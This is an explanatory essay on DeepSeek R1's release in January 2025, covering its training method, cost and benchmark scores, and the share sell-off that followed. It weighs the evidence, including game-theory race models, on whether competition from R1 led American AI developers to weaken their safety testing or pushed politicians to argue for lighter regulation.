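# How American AI developers responded to DeepSeek R1, and whether competition weakened their safeguards

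## DeepSeek R1 and the market shock of January 2025

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. On many tests it came close to o1, the best model that the American company OpenAI then sold to the public, and it cost far less to use. Anyone could also download it and run it without paying DeepSeek. On 27 January, investors sold American technology shares in large numbers, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value. The episode led people who work on AI safety to worry that American developers, with a cheap rival suddenly close behind them, might test their models less and release them sooner.

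DeepSeek was small, with a staff of 143 according to *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo by Pajot (2025) for the French institute Ifri. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023 as a subsidiary of the fund. High-Flyer's money allowed the company to do research without seeking profit.

### Reasoning models and open weights

A reasoning model is a language model that has been further trained to work through a problem before answering, whereas an ordinary chatbot starts its answer at once. It writes out a long chain of steps in which it tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. Longer chains tend to give better answers, as the technology news site The Decoder explained in its report on an early version of R1, but they use more computing power per question. OpenAI had introduced this type of product with o1-preview in September 2024. It showed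 users only a summary of the chain, while DeepSeek let them read the chain as it appeared.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to do this. DeepSeek started with its existing model V3 and gave it questions whose answers a computer program can check, such as maths problems with a definite result or code that must pass a set of tests. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer earned a reward for being correct and for keeping to a set format. The training program then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusted the model to make text like the high-scoring answers more likely.

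DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions to copy at this stage, but its score on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of steps also grew longer. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore went back to V3, trained it first on thousands of readable examples, and then alternated this kind of reinforcement learning with ordinary training on sample answers. The last round also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

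Other researchers could repeat the method quickly. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), a report from the Alan Turing Institute in London, describes a team in Hong Kong that had achieved much the same effect by 25 January, using 8,000 maths examples and a model about a hundredth of R1's size.

R1 has 671 billion weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, but DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) also permitted training other models on R1's output, and it released six smaller models made this way. Such a release is usually called "open weights". Mercer and colleagues avoid calling it open source in the full sense because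 DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this for copies that others run, as the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, pointed out about R1 in its newsletter. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further training by users could undo R1's protections.

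### How R1 compared with o1

In its notice, DeepSeek described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Guo and colleagues report scores that mostly support this claim for maths and programming, but support it less well in other areas.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | Competition programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
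| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so small gaps between R1's and o1's scores mean little. *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds o1 ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks with scores for both models. Epoch expects o1 to be somewhat better overall, since companies tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well.

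Some evidence of R1's ability also came from outside DeepSeek. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, R1 tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January in the ranking that corrected for style. The Center for AI Safety reported that R1 scored 9.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and no other publicly available system had scored higher when R1 was released.

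DeepSeek charged developers who used its servers $0.55 per million input tokens, or $0.14 for cached input, and $2.19 per million output tokens. The price for o1 was $60 per million output tokens. R1 nearly matched o1 at a much lower price, but it did not surpass what American companies could already do. Comparing V3 with American models, Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading laboratories in software efficiency.

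### What the $6 million paid for

The best-known figure about R1, a training cost of under $6 million, covers the final training run of V3, the base model on which DeepSeek later built R1. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published in late December. Many accounts give it as R1's training cost, and even Pajot, who doubts the number, discusses it that way.

The training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, reduced-capability chips that Nvidia sold in China. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $5.576 million. heise online's *DeepSeek* pointed out that the rent is hypothetical, and according to Pajot the company owns its data centres. DeepSeek's own report stated that the sum excludes earlier research and trial runs. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* noted that the general public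 had largely missed this caveat.

Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of lying about the training run. Epoch AI checked the arithmetic and found no sign of this. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens of training text. At that rate, the main part of the training, on 14.8 trillion tokens, would have taken about 55 days and cost about $5.3 million. V3 consists of many specialised parts and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights to process any one token, which helps explain the low cost. Epoch AI thought the cost was, if anything, rather high for a model of this design.

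The $5.576 million also leaves out the training that turned V3 into R1. Epoch AI estimated in January that this training cost around $1 million. Guo and colleagues put it lower in a revised version of their paper, at $294,000, again using $2 per chip-hour. Their figure brings the total to about $5.9 million, so the omission makes little difference.

The $6 million figure leaves out large costs for hardware, salaries and the experiments that came before the final run. Nobody outside the company knows what these cost. Pajot cites an estimate of $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's hardware and finds it more plausible than $6 million, but the estimate depends on an unproven claim that the company had 10,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips. Both numbers could be right, because $6 million is the rent for two months of computing and $1.6 billion is the price of buying the equipment. Comparing the cost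 of one training run with everything an American company spends made DeepSeek's advantage look much larger than it was, and gave investors a reason to doubt that the American firms' spending on chips was buying them a lead.

### From the November preview to the fall in Nvidia's shares

Specialists had two months' warning of R1. On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek (2024) put a preview, R1-Lite-Preview, on its website, claimed that it matched OpenAI's o1-preview on two maths benchmarks, and promised to publish the models soon. People outside the company tried it at once. One user in the forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* found it level with o1-preview on school competition maths but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. The same user noted that DeepSeek gave everyone 50 free messages a day, while OpenAI allowed its paying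 subscribers 30 a week with o1-preview.

DeepSeek (2024) published V3's weights and a technical paper on 26 December. Its phone app came out on 10 January, and R1 on 20 January.

Donald Trump was inaugurated the same day. That week, he rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. Two other Chinese companies also released models. Moonshot AI released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Doubao-1.5-pro on 22 January. Any of these events could have influenced what American developers did next, which makes the effect of R1 harder to isolate.

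Investors did not react to the release at first. Nvidia overtook Apple as the most valuable listed company in the world the same week R1 came out, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* (2025). DeepSeek's app then passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. NBC DFW reports that this happened over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, while Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) gives the date as Monday 27 January.

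On that Monday Nvidia's shares fell 17%, to $118.58. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in American history and more than double the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set the September before. Broadcom, another chipmaker, also fell 17%, Oracle fell 14%, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Shares in the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML fell too (Fortune, 2025). Trump called DeepSeek's arrival a "wake-up call" for American companies (DW, *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says*, 2025).

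Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing power, demand for Nvidia's chips would shrink. Analysts at the investment firm Cantor disagreed the same day and told clients to buy, because they expected better AI to increase the industry's demand for computing power. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made a similar argument. According to Pajot, the panic soon passed.

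When the shares fell on 27 January, R1's abilities, licence and price had been public for a week, and V3's training cost for a month. In explaining the sell-off, NBC DFW described V3, released in late December, and its cost of less than $6 million, but did not mention R1 by name. The main change between 20 and 27 January was that more people had heard of DeepSeek.

The release of R1 and the alarm over it were therefore separate events. An engineer at OpenAI or Google could have studied the preview in November and the full model on 20 January. Pressure from shareholders, journalists and politicians came mostly after the weekend of the 25th. A company's decision on 23 January may have been a reaction to the model, but not to the crash. A decision in early January may have been a reaction to V3 or the preview, but not to the full model.

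### The American developers and their safety procedures

Five American companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and o1, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. These four sold access to their leading models and kept the weights private, so R1 threatened their prices. The fifth, Meta, published the weights of its Llama models, and R1 had just displaced Llama as the strongest open model.

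Before releasing a major model, a developer may carry out pre-deployment testing. Its staff, sometimes with outside experts, check whether the model could give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also try to get around its safeguards, for instance by disguising a forbidden request. Thorough tests take time, and the finished model brings in no money during them. A rival's release could affect safety most directly by making each week of testing more expensive, because customers have somewhere else to go.

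The developer then usually publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card. It describes what the model can do, what risks the developer found and how the safety tests went. It is often the only evidence outsiders have that the tests took place. OpenAI had voluntarily committed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", as quoted by the Center for AI Safety, and to include its safety evaluations in them. A company under pressure could publish the card late, include less in it or not publish it at all.

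A safety framework is more general than either. It is a policy, written in advance, that sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what safeguards each requires. OpenAI, for example, rated its models' risk in areas that included persuasion, autonomous action, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer writes this policy itself and can change it, so a framework can become weaker even if the tests stay the same.

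Safety erosion here means a lasting reduction in the testing, safeguards, reporting or commitments that a developer applies to its models. A single hurried launch would be weak evidence of it, since companies had missed deadlines and cut corners before R1. The question is whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI lowered their safeguards in this way after January 2025 and, if so, whether they did it because of R1.

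## Two accounts of how R1 affected American developers

People who followed the industry gave two broad accounts of how R1 affected American developers. According to the race account, a cheap rival close behind them gave developers more to lose by being cautious, so they became less cautious. This would be a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its standards because others have done so or because it expects them to. According to the existing-plans account, the developers kept releasing the models they had already planned, and the pressure they felt came mostly from each other.

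Supporters of either account can accept that safeguards weakened in 2025, but they disagree about the cause. If a developer cut its tests to beat Google to a launch, that was a race to the bottom, but R1 may have had nothing to do with it.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out a formal version of the race account before OpenAI existed. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's s, which is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

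A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. They suggested that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

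In an example with e = 1, two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster. The leader has a capability of 1.6 and the follower 1.0, and both teams know both numbers. If the leader starts with a safety level of 0.9, its score is 0.7. The follower can beat that score with a safety level just below 0.3, which gives it almost a 30% chance of a working AI. If it lets the leader win, it gets nothing. So the follower cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

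The developers stop cutting safety when the leader's level falls to 0.6. The follower could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make its AI certain to cause a disaster, so it would gain nothing by trying. The leader wins, and its AI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

In equilibrium, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1 and the follower's capability rises from 1.0 to 1.4 while the leader's stays the same, the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. Lower enmity makes both cases safer. At e = 0.5, the leader takes full precautions when the gap is 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 60% when the gap is 0.2.

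### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams can become more dangerous by learning more about each other. In this part of the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling, µ, with every value equally likely. A high µ means that skill counts for more than skimping on safety. For two teams, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

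| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

With no information at e = 1 and µ = 2, both teams take full precautions. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. Since a win is worth 1, this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But the team already wins half the time, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

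When the teams know both capabilities, their precautions depend on the gap between them. Teams whose capabilities differ by at least 1 still take full precautions, but closely matched teams take very few. At µ = 2, three-quarters of pairs differ by less than 1, so the average danger is high.

The right-hand column of the table shows a limit of this result. When teams care less about losing and skill matters less, they are safer knowing both capabilities than knowing only their own. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability takes large risks even if that capability is far from its own. Teams are safest throughout when they know neither capability, but a company with customers and published test scores is never in that position.

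Adding a third team also raises the chance of disaster, from 42% to 53% at e = 1 and µ = 2 when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reached a similar conclusion in a model of firms dividing their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris's (2026) summary of their working paper, each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter the race.

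### R1 as a smaller gap and as news

Discussing R1 on 31 January, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that the company would produce better models but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). His prediction fits the model well, since in the model a leader with a smaller lead has less room for precautions, even if its own products are as good as before.

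R1 also gave American developers new information. With the weights and the training method, engineers at OpenAI or Google could measure the model themselves, which the November preview had not allowed. They could also see how little it took to turn a strong base model into a reasoning model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published the week after the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models. American developers therefore had reason to expect close rivals besides DeepSeek.

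The effect of such news depends on its content. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to two states and let luck affect who wins. A number they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 88% if it is 10.

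In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On average, public information is therefore safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. But the average is a poor guide to this case, because R1 showed that a rival was close.

In other models, the effect of the gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also deals with rival states, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe work by Stafford and others in which a wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow one when the rivals are very hostile. Predicting from theory that R1 would weaken safeguards therefore requires an assumption about how hostile the competitors were, as well as how close.

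### Observers who saw a race

Some people read events this way at once. On 27 January Altman said that having a new competitor was "invigorating" and promised to bring some releases forward. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, interpreted the promise as "I suppose I'll go faster and take less precautions."

Mowshowitz worried less about OpenAI's schedule than about a national panic over beating China, in which officials would press companies to give up even their voluntary safety work. He thought this would be self-defeating as well as dangerous, because a company cannot sensibly give its most valuable work to an AI it cannot control.

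Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, posted his own warning on the day of the share crash. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the industry was "stuck in a really bad equilibrium". He meant that even if one company wanted to develop AGI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up, which would lead everyone to speed up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) Adler's description is close to the two-team example, in which the follower's willingness to drop its precautions forces the leader to drop some too.

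Adler's post is weaker evidence about R1 than its date suggests. He left OpenAI late in 2024, before R1 came out, so the race he saw from inside the company had started earlier. He did not mention DeepSeek, although the technology site BGR said he seemed to be referring to it.

In March, Ledeatte (2025) predicted in *DeepSeek, ChatGPT and the race towards artificial general intelligence* that the new level of competition would probably speed up progress at the expense of safety. Like Mowshowitz, he was making a forecast, and neither could yet point to a test that a company had dropped because of R1.

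There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple version in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

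The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A player's general taste for risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were a little under twice as high if an opponent had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

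The results on opponents and position came from this later search, so they need to be replicated before they can count as strong evidence. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer that skips a test puts other people at risk.

If the patterns apply to companies, they suggest that R1 could have mattered in two ways. First, American developers could see a rival with weak safeguards doing well. *DeepSeek in Healthcare* (2025), a survey of research on DeepSeek's models, lists a comparison in which R1 gave significantly more unsafe responses than o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Second, a company that had fallen behind R1 might have taken more risks to catch up. This fits Meta, whose Llama had just lost its place as the strongest open model, better than OpenAI, which was still ahead.

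### The case for existing plans

Amodei's essay contains the most detailed argument that R1 changed little. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. American companies had trained their leading models roughly a year before V3, so a model of the same quality should have cost about a quarter as much by the end of 2024. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than the American models, by enough to halve the expected cost again. On the normal trend, V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models.

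He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and by that standard he judged DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million "on-trend at best". He expected American companies to match it soon without copying DeepSeek, because their own costs were falling at the usual rate. Mowshowitz largely accepted this analysis, so the two accounts disagree mostly about how companies behave and only a little about what DeepSeek had achieved.

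Amodei also thought people were alarmed by the wrong model. He considered V3 the real innovation and R1 essentially a repeat of what OpenAI had done with o1. Anthropic had noticed V3 when it came out in December. If other developers had too, they had made any necessary changes to their plans before the public heard of DeepSeek.

He had a stake in how R1 was received, since he ran a company that investors might have thought DeepSeek could undercut, and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. His essay discusses costs and chips but not safety testing. It supports the claim that R1 did not greatly surprise engineers, but it does not show what managers did under pressure from customers and shareholders.

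The second main argument for the existing-plans account is that American companies were already competing with each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team. An improvement by the third or fourth team matters only if it moves that team into second. Judging by the three-way tie on Chatbot Arena, Google was at least as close to OpenAI as DeepSeek was, and it had far more money and chips than DeepSeek. If OpenAI was already cutting corners on safety to stay ahead of Google, R1 gave it little reason to cut more.

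The model behind this argument assumes that every team minds losing to every other team equally, but American executives and officials were more worried about a Chinese company winning than an American one. Amodei himself warned that matching the United States in AI could help China take a commanding military lead. A company whose managers feared that outcome might take risks to stay ahead of DeepSeek that it would not take to stay ahead of Google.

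The size of the gap also matters in the model, relative to the most that a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose dropping them would save two months and a developer had a six-month lead. Its lead would be three times what a follower could gain that way, so it could keep full precautions at any level of enmity the model allows.

Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software efficiency, and Amodei estimated that V3 matched American models seven to ten months older. On those estimates, the leaders could have kept all their tests and stayed ahead. Supporters of the race account can reply that the lead in reasoning models was shorter, since R1 appeared four months after o1-preview. Safety work also takes researchers' time and computing power all year, so a company might gain more by cutting it than the length of the final tests suggests.

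### Cheaper and faster products can still be safe

Even if R1 pushed companies to change their products, they could respond without weakening their safeguards. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), R1 stood out for its price rather than its capability. A company facing a cheaper rival can lower its own price.

Prices had also been falling for years for technical reasons. Amodei noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost users about a tenth as much as the original GPT-4, which had come out 15 months earlier, and did better on almost all benchmarks. A price cut of this kind is not evidence of how long the developer spent on testing. A cut that comes out of profits is more worrying because it leaves less money for everything else, including safety staff.

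An earlier launch date alone also does not show that a company skipped safety tests. The company may have finished them sooner with more staff, or released a model that had already passed them. Publishing a model's weights, however, directly affects safety because the developer gives up control of the copies. The size of that effect depends on what the model can do and what people could already download.

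*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It also says they neglect rare catastrophic risks, citing a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities. This suggests that any harm R1 did was mainly to tests such as those of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, because customers can't tell when a developer shortens such a test, though they do notice when a chatbot makes things up or insults them.

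Rivals may also hold each other back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If that risk is low, they always race. If it is high, the leader does better to pause when it gets too far ahead of the research, and wait until either the research or its rival catches up. For risks in between, either pattern can persist.

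Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about how information affects restraint. In their model, firms find restraint harder to sustain when they can hide their progress, because one firm can build a lead in secret before the other responds. On this view, DeepSeek's openness about R1 should have made restraint easier. The models reach different results because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model choose their precautions once, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model can keep reacting to each other.

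This gives only limited support to the existing-plans account. If American companies believed in early 2025 that their models could not yet cause a disaster large enough to ruin the companies, they were in the low-risk case, where both firms race. But they would have raced without R1 too.

Complaints about haste predate R1. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI, left in 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left the company. If OpenAI shortened its tests in 2025, it may simply have been continuing an earlier trend.

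### What would tell the accounts apart

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes conditions for some actors, so that researchers can estimate its effect without designing a trial. R1's release resembles one in some ways. It came from outside the American industry, on a known date that no American developer chose.

The comparison to make is with the counterfactual, meaning what American companies would have done had DeepSeek not released R1. Nobody can observe that, so one has to infer it from other evidence. A change in safeguards would support the race account if it met four conditions:

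- It began after R1.
- It departed from the prior trend, the change already under way before R1.
- It was larger at the companies most exposed to R1.
- No confounder explains it, that is, no other event at about the same time that could have had the same effect.

A hypothetical example shows why the comparison between companies matters. One developer is highly exposed to R1 and cuts its testing from ten weeks per model to six. Another is barely exposed and cuts its testing from ten weeks to eight. Something other than R1 presumably accounts for the second developer's two-week cut, and it probably affected the first developer too. The estimated effect of R1 is therefore the remaining two weeks of the first developer's four-week cut. This estimate is sound only if both developers would have changed their testing by the same amount without R1, and if R1 did not affect the second developer.

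OpenAI and Meta were arguably the most exposed to competition from R1. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much as DeepSeek for a reasoning model's output, and Meta had lost its lead in open models. Google was less exposed because it earns most of its money from advertising. If R1 led developers to weaken their safeguards, the effect should have appeared first and most clearly at OpenAI and Meta.

Direct evidence of motive, such as an internal message that names DeepSeek as the reason for shortening a test, would also help a lot. Public statements are weaker evidence, because an executive who wants fewer rules has a reason to exaggerate the threat from China, and one talking to investors has a reason to play it down.

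### Weaknesses of the test

The most serious problem is that the test has no clean control group. R1 was available everywhere, and all five of the main American developers competed with it in some way. They also reacted to each other. Suppose OpenAI rushed a launch because of R1, and Google then rushed one because of OpenAI. Both launches would be effects of R1, but a comparison between the two companies would show no difference. The test can therefore miss a real effect, most likely if the whole industry moved together, as the race account implies.

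With only five companies, a pattern could also easily appear by chance. Each releases a few major models a year, and each was exposed in a different way. Someone who chose the measure of exposure after seeing the results could make almost any company look the most exposed.

The starting date is uncertain, since a developer could have reacted to the preview or to V3. If a company changed its plans in December 2024 because of DeepSeek, a comparison that starts on 20 January would count that change as part of the earlier trend and make R1's effect look smaller. Public pressure came later, so *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how discussion of R1 spread on a social network, dates the event to 27 January.

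A slow effect would be hard to detect whatever starting date was used. Armstrong and colleagues described a ratchet in which each team reduces its precautions slightly, then slightly more as others follow. Such a decline would show up over a year or two, and many other things happened in that time. It could also look just like an earlier trend continuing.

Other events in the same weeks make R1's effect harder to isolate. Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI safety gave companies that expected less regulation a reason to spend less on safety, regardless of DeepSeek. Companies had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, so several new or revised policies would have appeared around then anyway.

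It is also unclear what would have happened without R1. Given Kimi k1.5 and the quick replication in Hong Kong, another cheap reasoning model would probably have reached the market in the following months. R1 may only have brought the pressure forward by a short time. If so, even a company that reacted strongly to R1 might have had much the same safeguards a year later without it.

Finally, outsiders cannot see most safeguards. Companies rarely publish how many weeks they spent on a test, how many people worked on it or whether a manager overruled the testers. System cards give a partial view, and a less detailed card can mean either that the company ran fewer tests or that it reported less about the same tests. Prices, launch dates and published weights are much easier to track but only loosely related to safety.

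Because of these problems, failing to find an effect would not prove that there was none. A clear finding of an effect would be more informative, particularly if a company cut a specific safeguard soon after R1 and gave DeepSeek as the reason. Written policies are one place to look. Some contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. The race model predicts that a leader will respond this way when its follower cuts corners.

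The table sets out what one would expect to find on each account.

| | If R1 set off a race to the bottom | If companies followed existing plans |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | Companies move launches forward after R1 and leave less time for tests | Companies keep to their schedules or react to American rivals |
| Prices | Prices fall abruptly after R1, faster than costs | Prices keep falling at about the earlier rate |
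| Weights | Companies with closed models publish weights in reply to R1, after fewer checks than usual | Companies keep their earlier policies, or publish weights after full checks |
| Testing | Tests become shorter and system cards later or thinner after R1, most of all at OpenAI and Meta | Testing stays the same, or declines at a rate set before R1 |
| Written policies | Companies loosen their safeguards or add competitor clauses, and cite DeepSeek or similar rivals | Companies make revisions they had already scheduled, for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek |

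## R1 as an argument against AI regulation

R1 could also have weakened safeguards by leading politicians to repeal AI laws or not to pass them. Such laws can stop a race to the bottom because they hold every competitor to the same minimum. Without them, developers would have faced fewer constraints even if none had changed its own policies. In 2025, several politicians, investors and companies argued that a strong Chinese model was a reason for lighter rules.

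### Alarm about DeepSeek and blame for regulation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, linked R1 to regulation most directly. On the day of the share crash, he posted that R1 showed the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI safety. He wrote that the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*.

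According to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, also blamed the Biden administration's AI policies for DeepSeek's progress. He said the policies had "impeded" American leadership.

Other well-known reactions named DeepSeek but did not call for fewer rules. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and ally of Trump, called its arrival AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that surprised Americans in 1957. The comparison does not obviously favour less government, since the United States responded to Sputnik by founding NASA and increasing federal funding for science education.

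Trump addressed his "wake-up call" to American industries, which he said should be "laser-focused on competing to win" (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, Trump said no. He expected AI to become much cheaper and called that "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2025), a group that studies internet policy.

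Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, used the same phrase as Trump and warned that a country that fell behind in AI would fall behind everywhere. *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Mintz, quotes his speech but finds no sign that Congress will speed up AI legislation.

NOTUS's *China's DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* found that both parties in Congress saw a threat but had no common response to it. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, wanted to stop China from obtaining the most advanced American models. John Cornyn, a Republican, thought DeepSeek's openness was good news because American companies could build on its work. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, wanted much more restriction, and in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), his office announced a bill to cut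 Chinese AI off from American technology and money.

Some people also doubted that R1 was a Sputnik moment. CSIS called it a new chapter in the AI race instead, and Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman, questioned the comparison at a House hearing on DeepSeek in April (Stevens, 2025).

### Thierer's testimony and Vance's speech

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the fullest version of the argument at the same hearing. Thierer (2025) reminded the subcommittee that he had told Congress ten months earlier that America was lucky not to face a surprise from China. He said that R1 was that surprise, and that Alibaba and Tencent had followed it with strong models in less than two months.

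He thought export controls could not contain China, so the United States had to stay ahead by innovating faster. He considered the freedom to innovate America's main advantage, and gave Congress eight recommendations for protecting it. Most, such as attracting foreign engineers, expanding the energy supply and supporting open models, had little to do with safety rules. But he also asked for a national framework that would either override almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals with federal law, which is called preemption, or put a moratorium on them.

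R1 gave Thierer a new example for a proposal he already supported. He had called for a moratorium on state AI laws as early as May 2024, eight months before R1. In February 2025, R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3* called the growing patchwork of state and local rules perhaps the greatest policy threat to American AI. Thierer asked for the moratorium again when he testified to another House subcommittee in May 2025. He argued from competition with China but mentioned DeepSeek only in his footnotes.

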